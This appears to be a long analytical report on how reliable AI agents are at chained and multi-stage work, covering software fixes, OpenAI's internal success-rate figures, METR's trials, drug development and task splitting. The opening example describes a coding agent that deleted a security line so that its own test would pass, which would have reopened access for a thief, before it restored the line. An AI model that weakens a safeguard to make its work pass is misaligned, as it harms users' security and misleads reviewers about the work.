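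Now the agent can work out the cause. A password change cancels every long-lived token but doesn't give the current browser a new one. When the customer opens the next page, the browser sends the cancelled token and the site logs the customer out.

The agent's first edit deletes the line that cancels the tokens. This makes the agent's own test pass but breaks an older test that checks whether a password change logs out every other device. The edit would have let the thief stay logged in. The agent restores the line and adds code that gives the current browser a fresh token. All the tests pass, and the agent submits the change for review.

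| Step | What it needs from earlier steps | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Only the fault report | Later steps fail or make no sense |
| Reproduce the fault | Knowledge of how customers log in | The test passes although customers still have the problem |
| Find the cause | A test that fails | The edit does not make the test pass |
| Edit | The cause | The agent's own test, within seconds |
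| Run all the tests | The edit | Older tests, within minutes |
| Revise | Which test failed, and why | The same tests, run again |
| Submit | A version that passes | A reviewer, hours or days later |

The agent could have read several files at once, but it had no reason to try the "remember me" box until its first test passed, or to revise the edit until the older test failed.

Quick tests suit agents because a failed attempt takes only minutes. Suppose a fix has a 40% chance of being right and the tests always show whether it is. Five independent attempts would then succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5), while an agent without tests would have to submit its first guess. Real attempts by one model are not independent, so the gain from retrying alone is smaller. But a failed test also gives the agent information, in this case that the deleted line had a purpose.

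The tests help only with what they cover. Without the older test, the first edit would have passed, and the agent would have reported success after opening a security hole. A reviewer would have noticed the problem only if they knew why the site cancels the tokens.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. The November report's main result is that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

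Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This is probably because monitoring repeats similar checks on numbers the system already records. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and some of its faults may appear only under heavy use.

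These figures are estimates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether the work in each session had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours work that is easy to check. It revised the method for the November report, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

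The condition "without human help" would also have cut the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data by more than half, because more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention. Yet a researcher who answers one question from an agent halfway through such a task may still save most of a day.

Changes in what people delegate also make the trend harder to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and the agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

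The bias can also run the other way, because people who trust their agents more may give them vaguer and more difficult work. There is some evidence of this. OpenAI's researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks by the summer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The doubling from 23% to 46% probably reflects both better agents and different tasks, in unknown proportions.

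Other records from OpenAI do suggest that agents have become useful for chained work. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and fewer of them come to several teams' troubleshooting office hours. One team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Troubleshooting resembles the logout fault because the researcher usually finds out quickly whether the experiment now runs.

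The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop".

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. This claim is compatible with an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows for human direction and excludes poorly defined work. Such a system still needs a supervisor who can tell which work it has completed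 successfully.

Google's assessment of its own research is more reserved. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that AI is automating some components but people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

Naam bases his case against METR's chart on these data from OpenAI and Google. He compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the length expected from benchmarks. To get the expected length, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, to a METR time horizon. For matching models, the expected length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times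 Google's.

Naam's largest ratios come from the best model available on 1 September. He estimates its 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

The result is only twelve minutes, even though agents complete almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, because success falls slowly with task length. The table applies METR's curve to OpenAI's November figures, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each group's range.

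| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation gives 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the table, the 80% length hardly grows in seven months, but the 50% length doubles about every five months, compared with METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Whether OpenAI's progress looks slow therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 80% lengths are also less certain than the 50% lengths, because they are far below the two hours at which these data begin.

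Naam discusses three objections to his argument. The first, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, matters most for his largest ratios. METR's direct tests in November gave recent models a time horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours rather than 26.7. Eight hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a gap of 30 to 40 times is easier to defend than one of 133.

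Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI has, a choice he calls irresponsible. A large lead looks unlikely for public models, though unreleased models could be further apart. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

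The remaining objection is that some tasks may have been impossible. A benchmark designer can remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, agents would have completed 58% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the longer ones. The 80% length would then be about 44 minutes instead of 16, which would still leave a gap of more than tenfold.

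### What else could produce the gap

An hour of human work may not represent the same amount of work in the two measures. METR's human times suit a newcomer to the code, who may take 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer, judging by the four issues METR compared. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, 16 minutes on OpenAI's scale could be 1.4 to 5 hours on METR's. Adding the correction for impossible tasks raises the range to roughly 4 to 13 hours, which includes the 8 hours estimated from METR's tests.

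These two differences could account for the whole gap, but nobody has measured either of them on OpenAI's tasks, and four issues are a small basis for such a large adjustment. Even if the differences do explain the gap, Naam is still right that a company whose staff know their own code well should expect agents to take over much shorter pieces of their work than METR's chart suggests.

Goals at work are also less clear than in a benchmark. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why this week's training run is slower than last week's. The agent reports a plausible cause, but the researcher wanted to know whether to stop the run and never wrote that down. Other information may exist only in people's memories, such as a decision made in a meeting to stop using a certain library. An agent that doesn't know about the decision can write working code that the team has to throw away.

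Task selection, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller than it would on a random sample of research tasks. An agent in a benchmark attempts every task, whereas researchers can keep for themselves the work they expect an agent to get wrong. This raises the agent's success rate inside the company.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Quality standards are another possible cause, and METR has tested their effect directly. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

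Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. The finding that they would reject about half of the agents' passing changes already accounts for this strictness. Some of their objections concerned style and other aspects of code quality, but the maintainers also found changes that broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

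The agents in this study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after reading the reviewer's comments. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only small repairs. The study is good evidence that a benchmark score overstates how much finished work an agent produces, but it does not show that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

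In earlier work from 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts by hand, none was ready to merge. The typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to finish an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

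By this measure, the agent saved the developer two thirds of the work, although a maintainer would not have accepted any of the results without changes. The time a developer actually saves depends on how long they take to understand and check code they did not write.

### Whether agents make developers faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affect the speed of experienced software developers. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for years. They listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

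The tools were mostly chat assistants and code editors with built-in AI, which are much weaker than current agents. The participants also knew their projects so well that there was little for an assistant to explain. The result is a poor guide to what agents do for developers today. The mistaken belief still matters, because companies still rely on what their staff tell them. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. This shows how much researchers value the agents, but not how much faster the researchers work with them.

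METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported its first results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the original trial were now about 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considered these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it difficult to measure how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

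A simple calculation shows why a moderately reliable agent can either save time or waste it. Suppose a developer spends time *c* on instructing an agent and checking its work, and does the task personally if the agent fails. If the task takes a person time *t* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected time with the agent = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

The agent saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*. At a success rate of 46%, delegating a two-hour task is worthwhile if instructions and checks take less than 55 minutes. At 35%, the limit for a six-hour task is just over two hours. Delegating a longer task can therefore save more time even though the agent fails at it more often, provided that checking doesn't take proportionally longer and that the developer can recognise a failure. A failure that the developer misses does more harm than this formula accounts for.

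The formula leaves out the time an agent takes, because the developer can do something else in the meantime. People increasingly work this way. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day in October.

Faster developers do not necessarily make a company's research faster, since experiments also need computing power and somebody has to choose them. METR examined this question at Anthropic and found in November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. The result is also hard to compare with Google's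 finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration, because the companies differ and progress on clearly defined tasks is only part of research.

### Other chained work

Codex was first aimed at software developers, but Johnston and colleagues found that in the first half of 2026 its use grew fastest among non-developers. Much of these users' work also consists of steps that depend on earlier ones, but the feedback they get is less reliable than software tests.

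Data analysis looks very similar to programming. An agent loads the files, cleans them, combines them, fits a model and draws a chart, and each step uses the output of the one before. A missing column causes an error, but if the agent combines two tables wrongly and counts some customers twice, the program still runs and the chart still looks reasonable. An analyst who anticipates such mistakes can add checks, such as comparing the number of customers before and after the tables are combined.

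In security testing, an agent has the owner's permission to look for weaknesses in a system. It might list the services a server runs, find one with a known flaw, use the flaw to get a password and try the password elsewhere. Each attempt gets a quick response, and a successful break-in is easy to prove because the agent can show a file it should not have been able to read. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the agent may have missed a flaw, and the owner may not learn of it until a real attacker gets in.

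Some mathematical work can be tested very strictly, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

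For many office tasks, the only test is whether a knowledgeable person accepts the result. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that the tasks Epoch AI took from its own work included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. An agent can revise a draft article as often as it revises code, but it must wait for an editor to judge whether each new version is better. This makes each round slower and more expensive, and the editor's time soon limits the number of rounds.

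## Dependent projects and drug discovery

In drug development, it can take six or seven years to find out whether the first major decision was right, whereas an editor can judge a draft article within a day. Companies now use AI at almost every stage of drug development, but people still run each project as a whole, and AI mostly does single-response and chained tasks within it.

### From a biological target to an approved drug

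A drug programme begins with the choice of a target. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), scar tissue gradually builds up in the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company, looked for a target using software that ranks candidates by combining biological data from scarred tissue with scientific papers and patents. TNIK, an enzyme that IPF researchers had largely overlooked, ranked highly. Producing such a ranking is a single-response task. Scientists can judge whether the reasons for choosing TNIK are plausible before they act on them, but they cannot yet tell whether blocking it will help patients.

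Agents can do a longer version of this work. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a chained task in which a coordinating agent assigns analyses to specialist agents, and a reviewing agent asks for more work where the evidence is incomplete. One analysis covered 55,984 clinical trials and linked a drug's progress to how specific its target was to certain cell types. The agents produce hypotheses that still need testing.

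The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that Insilico's software generated molecules that would bond to part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket in the enzyme. Chemists make the most promising molecules, test them and use the results to design the next batch. Insilico typically makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Proposing one structure is a single-response task, while the whole cycle is a chained task in which feedback takes days or weeks instead of minutes.

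Researchers then study the best molecule in cells and animals to see whether it works and how toxic it is. AI models can predict some kinds of toxicity from a molecule's structure. Each prediction is a single-response task that helps chemists drop poor molecules early, but it does not replace the experiments. Even the experiments are an imperfect guide to what happens in people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* followed 281 therapies for at least ten years after their first published animal study. Half reached a human study of some kind, but only 5% received approval.

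Human testing has three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. In phase 2, researchers look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3, they test it in a larger group, generally against a placebo or an existing treatment. Companies use AI to choose which patients to study and to predict whether a trial will succeed. Such a prediction is a single-response task with very late feedback, like the advice about fixing a mortgage rate. But if a company designs a trial around the prediction, years of work depend on that one answer.

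Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug. AI systems help write the documents for this review. Drafting one section is a single-response task, because an expert can correct the draft before submission. Assembling an application from dozens of source documents is a chained task, because an error in one summary can spread to others.

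### How a wrong target surfaces

The averages in the table come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) and cover drugs developed between 2000 and 2018. The last column applies the paper's success rates to 1,000 programmes that begin laboratory and animal studies.

| Stage | Time until the next stage begins | Share that move on | Programmes remaining |
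|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 31 months | 68.0% | 680 |
| Phase 1 | 17 months | 60.2% | 409 |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | 35.9% | 147 |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | 65.5% | 96 |
| FDA review | 16 months | 88.3% | 85 |

The whole process takes 117 months, or nearly ten years, and 8.5% of programmes succeed. The calculation is the same as in the *p*^*n* model, except that each stage has its own success rate:

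0.680 × 0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.085

More recent figures are less favourable. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* covers 2014 to 2023 and gives success rates of 47% in phase 1, 28% in phase 2, 55% in phase 3 and 92% at review. Together these imply that 6.7% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market, compared with 12.5% in the older data. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the median time for clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, compared with about seven years for the human trials and review in the table. The three sources use different samples and methods, so not all of the difference reflects a change over time.

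Now suppose a team chooses a protein that is abundant in scarred lungs as a result of the scarring but plays no part in causing it. The chemists may still find an excellent molecule that blocks the protein. The drug may also seem to work in mice if scarring develops differently in mice than in people. Healthy volunteers then tolerate it well, because its safety has little to do with whether the target matters in the disease. The researchers learn that patients are no better off only in phase 2. At the average durations, phase 2 starts after four years and ends after nearly seven, not counting the time spent choosing the target.

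This team need not have made any mistakes after the first one. Success in the early stages is also weak evidence that the target is right. If half of all programmes have the wrong target, and these pass the early stages as often as the others, half of the drugs entering phase 2 will still have the wrong target. If drugs with the right target then pass phase 2 70% of the time and the rest pass 2% of the time, the overall success rate is 36%, almost exactly the figure in the table. The true proportions are unknown, but this example shows how a single early decision could account for much of the failure in phase 2.

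### Trials as checkpoints

The human trials already have checkpoints, where work stops until a person approves it or it passes a test. In the United States, a company must apply to the FDA before giving a new drug to people. The results of each phase must then be good enough to justify the next, and the FDA must approve the drug before the company can sell it.

These stops come in a sensible order, since the cheaper tests generally come before the most expensive one. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a single programme costs about $12 million for laboratory and animal studies, $7 million for phase 1, $21 million for phase 2 and $89 million for phase 3. Phase 3 therefore costs more than twice as much as everything before it, but only 147 of the 1,000 programmes get that far. A low success rate at an early checkpoint can thus be a good sign. Norstella attributes part of the decline in phase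 1 success to biological measurements that show earlier when a drug lacks the desired effect, so that companies can stop before the larger trials.

A checkpoint can only catch the faults it tests for. Phase 1 protects later patients from a toxic drug but usually provides little evidence about the target. A stage may also run for a long time without a formal check. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (2026), Mukherjee describes an AI agent that made a small error and carried on, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. If an agent mislabels a batch of results during molecule design, chemists could build several rounds of work on the error before the next formal checkpoint, which may be months later.

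### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug against TNIK, is the most advanced test of a target chosen with AI. The company's software also generated the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that moving from target discovery to a candidate for formal preclinical development took about 18 months. A phase 1 trial then found the drug acceptably safe in 78 healthy people.

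*Nature Medicine* published the results of a small phase 2a trial in June 2025. Researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients with IPF to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor the trial staff knew who was getting the drug. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects occurred at similar rates in all groups.

The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The results were better at higher doses, as one would expect if the drug works.

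But each group had only about 18 patients, so the averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group that runs from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the average in the 60-milligram group was about as uncertain, the 119-millilitre difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 136 millilitres, so chance alone could explain it. The researchers also described the quality-of-life data as largely inconclusive. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial but did not establish that the drug works.

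Insilico started phase 3 in July 2026. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, describes a trial of 320 patients at 47 centres in China that compares the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The main outcome is how fast patients lose lung capacity. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. Full results therefore cannot arrive before autumn 2027, and will probably take longer because all 320 patients must enrol and complete 52 weeks.

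McTiernan argues that phase 2a settled whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule, and that the only open question is whether the benefit will last. This seems right about the molecule, which reached patients and was reasonably safe. But a target is right only if acting on it helps patients, and the 12-week result doesn't establish this because it could be due to chance. Phase 3 is the first strong test of the decision to pursue TNIK.

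Even a success would be limited evidence about AI in general, because more than half of all drugs that enter phase 3 eventually win approval (58% in the data from Sertkaya and colleagues, and 51% as implied by Norstella's rates). One approval would show that a programme of this kind can work, but not that AI chooses targets better than people do. A clear benefit in IPF would count for somewhat more, because it is a harder test than most and several well-funded programmes have failed there.

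### Trial results for AI-discovered drugs

A larger sample is more informative than one drug, but existing samples are still small. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published an analysis of more than 100 biotechnology companies that had built their research around AI. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, these companies had taken 75 compounds into human trials since 2015. Of the 24 compounds with a phase 1 result, 21 succeeded, but only four of ten succeeded in phase 2.

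The phase 1 rate of 87.5% is well above the industry averages of 60.2% and 47% given earlier, while the phase 2 rate of 40% is closer to the usual range. With so few compounds, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 68% to 97% for phase 1 and 12% to 74% for phase 2. The evidence of an advantage in phase 1 is fairly strong, but in phase 2 AI-discovered drugs could be doing much better or much worse than others.

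A May 2026 update, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), compares AI-enabled programmes at small biopharmaceutical companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. This is fairer than a comparison with the industry average, because small companies may differ from large ones in how readily they stop a drug. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for the other programmes. Phase 2 success rates were about equal, and there were too few phase 3 results to analyse. The sample is again small, because IQVIA included only programmes where it had verified the use of AI.

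A common interpretation is that AI produces better molecules but does not yet choose better targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. ProMarket likewise argues that AI has largely solved the problem of bad molecules but has "barely" touched the problem of wrong biological bets.

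Some failures fit this account. Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its lead programme in 2025 because early signs of a benefit did not last. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had limited effect. In both cases, the problem was doubt about whether the drug would help patients.

AI may explain less of the phase 1 advantage than it appears to. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes pursue well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. IQVIA's comparison controls for company size but, as far as Roland describes it, not for how familiar the target is.

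The same fact weakens the claim that AI is bad at choosing targets. In IQVIA's sample, the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew. Ordinary phase 2 results in these programmes are weak evidence of how well AI chooses targets, because people chose most of those targets. Programmes like rentosertib, in which AI helped to find both the target and the molecule, are still rare. The evidence so far suggests that AI-designed molecules do well in early safety trials, but hardly anyone has tested AI-chosen targets in large trials.

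### Whether AI can shorten the whole project

AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* reported in November 2026 that the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade. One can judge whether this is realistic by checking which stages of development could be shortened to save those four years.

Some of that time could come from finding the molecule faster. Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with a traditional 2.5 to 4 years, which would save one to three years. These are the company's own figures, and a programme that starts from a well-studied target may take less time anyway. Clinical development follows this stage and takes a median of 10 years, according to IQVIA, so even the largest saving would shorten the two together by only about a fifth, from 14 years to 11.

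Faster writing saves much less time. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects drug companies' claims about AI writing tools. Merck, for example, says AI cut the work on a fully reviewed first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. All of the claims come from companies that use or sell the tools, and nobody has independently replicated them. Finishing a report takes an average of 83 days after the trial data are final. Eliminating the whole delay would save less than three months per report, and other work can often continue in the meantime.

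The remaining time would have to come from the trials, where some delays have biological causes. IPF worsens slowly, so researchers need months of measurements to tell a useful drug from a useless one. Detecting rare side effects requires large numbers of people. In the data from Sertkaya and colleagues, a company runs an average of three phase 3 trials with about 630 patients each. If half of them take the drug, that is 945 people. A side effect that appears in none of them could still affect as many as one patient in 315, at the 95% confidence level. A better model of the disease might predict which side effects to look for, but regulators will want to see that the prediction holds in patients.

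Biology determines only part of a trial's length, though. Patients take rentosertib for 12 weeks in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase 3, a total of about 15 months, whereas the average phase 2 lasts 34 months and the average phase 3 lasts 38. Much of the remaining time is spent preparing sites, finding patients and analysing results, which AI might help to speed up. So far, however, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer overall in 2025 and that the gaps between them grew by three months. A cut from 12 years to 8 is possible in principle, but faster discovery alone will probably not achieve it. The stages that have recently slowed would have to become much faster.

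Better early choices could matter more than speed. In the earlier example, half of all programmes had the wrong target. If AI reduced that share to a quarter and changed nothing else, Phase 2 success would rise from 36% to 53%, and 125 of every 1,000 programmes would reach the market instead of 85. Using the stage costs above, spending per approved drug, including failures, would fall by about $96 million. Halving the cost of laboratory and animal studies would save only about $69 million per approved drug and would produce no additional drugs.

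Each drug in this example takes as long to develop as before, but patients get almost 50% more drugs. A company cannot quickly find out whether its AI system has improved target selection. Testing the system on old trials, as Stanford's researchers did when they looked for patterns in past results, could be unfair because the system's data may include those drugs or reflect what scientists learned from their failures. A fair test requires predicting the results of unfinished trials and then waiting several years for them.

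### Research programmes and laboratory agents

A scientific research programme is also a dependent project, but its stages have no fixed order, unlike the phases of a drug's clinical trials. A laboratory investigating why cells in the eye die may get an unexpected result and replace the original question. A negative result can be valuable if it rules out an explanation, whereas a failed phase 3 trial usually ends a drug's development for that disease. No regulator decides whether each stage of basic research has succeeded, so scientists and their funders have to notice for themselves that an early assumption was wrong.

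*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical research as a loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis. To take part, an AI system would have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Zitnik contrasts this with mathematics, where methods that generate and score many candidate solutions have improved on decades-old results. A program can often check a mathematical candidate immediately and at almost no cost, whereas a biological experiment is slow and expensive and may still leave several explanations open.

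One system has completed part of this loop with laboratory scientists. *Robin* (2025) describes a group of agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, mainly in older people. The agents read scientific papers, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and suggested compounds to test. People ran the experiments on cells, and another agent analysed the data to guide the next round. Of the compounds tested, the drug ripasudil had the strongest effect.

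Robin was the first to propose drugs of this type for dry macular degeneration on the grounds that they improve the clearing of debris, although researchers had already suggested them for other diseases of the retina. It combined findings already in the literature into a hypothesis that held up in a laboratory test. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil for glaucoma, so some of the safety questions have answers. Trials in patients, where most drugs fail, are still needed to establish whether it slows vision loss from dry macular degeneration.

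Robin's work was a chained task, but later trials would make it the start of a dependent project. The system also needed help with its own part of the work, because its data-analysis agent relied heavily on carefully written instructions from experts. Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* reports on Biomni, a Stanford research assistant that can also save scientists time on research tasks. But faster analysis does not make cells grow faster, so it shortens the loop only slightly if experiments already take up most of the time.

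In Zitnik's proposal, people still choose which experiments to pursue. The AI system would continuously review the hypotheses against new results and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record could be especially useful in projects that last longer than most people stay in one job. When a trial shows that a target was wrong, the company needs to know which of its other programmes relied on the same evidence. If nobody recorded why the team chose the target, those programmes may continue for years before their own trials reveal the same mistake.

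## Dividing long tasks into short ones

An agent that fails at most week-long jobs may succeed at nearly every hour-long one, so a company could split a week's work into hour-long pieces and give each piece to a different agent. Whether this shortens the task depends on how the pieces are related. A thousand separate mathematics problems were never one long task. But if each piece needs the result of the one before, as in a database migration, the chain of steps stays the same length however many agents share it. Even so, each agent has only a short part of the chain to complete, and somebody can check the work at each handoff.

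### What splitting gains and what it requires

Splitting a chain does not by itself make it more reliable. If agents get each step right 99% of the time, ten agents doing ten steps each will all succeed with probability (0.99^10)^10, or 37%, the same as one agent doing all 100 steps.

The improvement comes from the checks. Suppose a perfect test follows each ten-step piece, and a second agent redoes any piece that fails. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of completing the whole job rises to 91%, for about 10% more work. Testing only at the end, and redoing the whole job once if it fails, would give a 60% chance for 63% more work. If the tests after each piece miss a fifth of the failures, the 91% falls to 76%.

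A fresh start can also make each step more reliable, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiment, and a new agent doesn't have the previous agent's mistakes in its context.

Dividing a task this way assumes that someone can specify the pieces in advance, check each result and pass on what the next worker needs to know. Fixing the website logout fault only partly meets these conditions, because the result of the first test determined what to try next, and a worker who did not know why the site cancels old tokens could have opened a security hole.

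Drug development does not meet the second condition at its most important point, because dividing the work among more teams or agents does not produce evidence about the target any sooner. How far a task can be shortened therefore depends on the task and on what people already know about it.

The need to pass on context also arises in training. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a model on recorded runs that were too long for its context window by cutting each run into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task and the agent's reading of the source material. After this training, the model's score on reproducing research papers rose from 39% to 56%. Some of that gain may have come from the extra examples, so it doesn't show how much the overlaps and repeated openings helped.

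### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme demonstration of splitting uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. In earlier tests, a single model had to produce the whole list of moves. Leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 to 63 moves), but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

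*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate agent for every move. Each agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent.

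Several copies of the agent voted on each move, and the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes won. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. Over *s* steps, the chance of making no mistakes is

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, made roughly one error in 1,000 moves. At that rate, the formula gives the following results for the 20-disk puzzle.

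| Lead needed to win the vote | Errors per step | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

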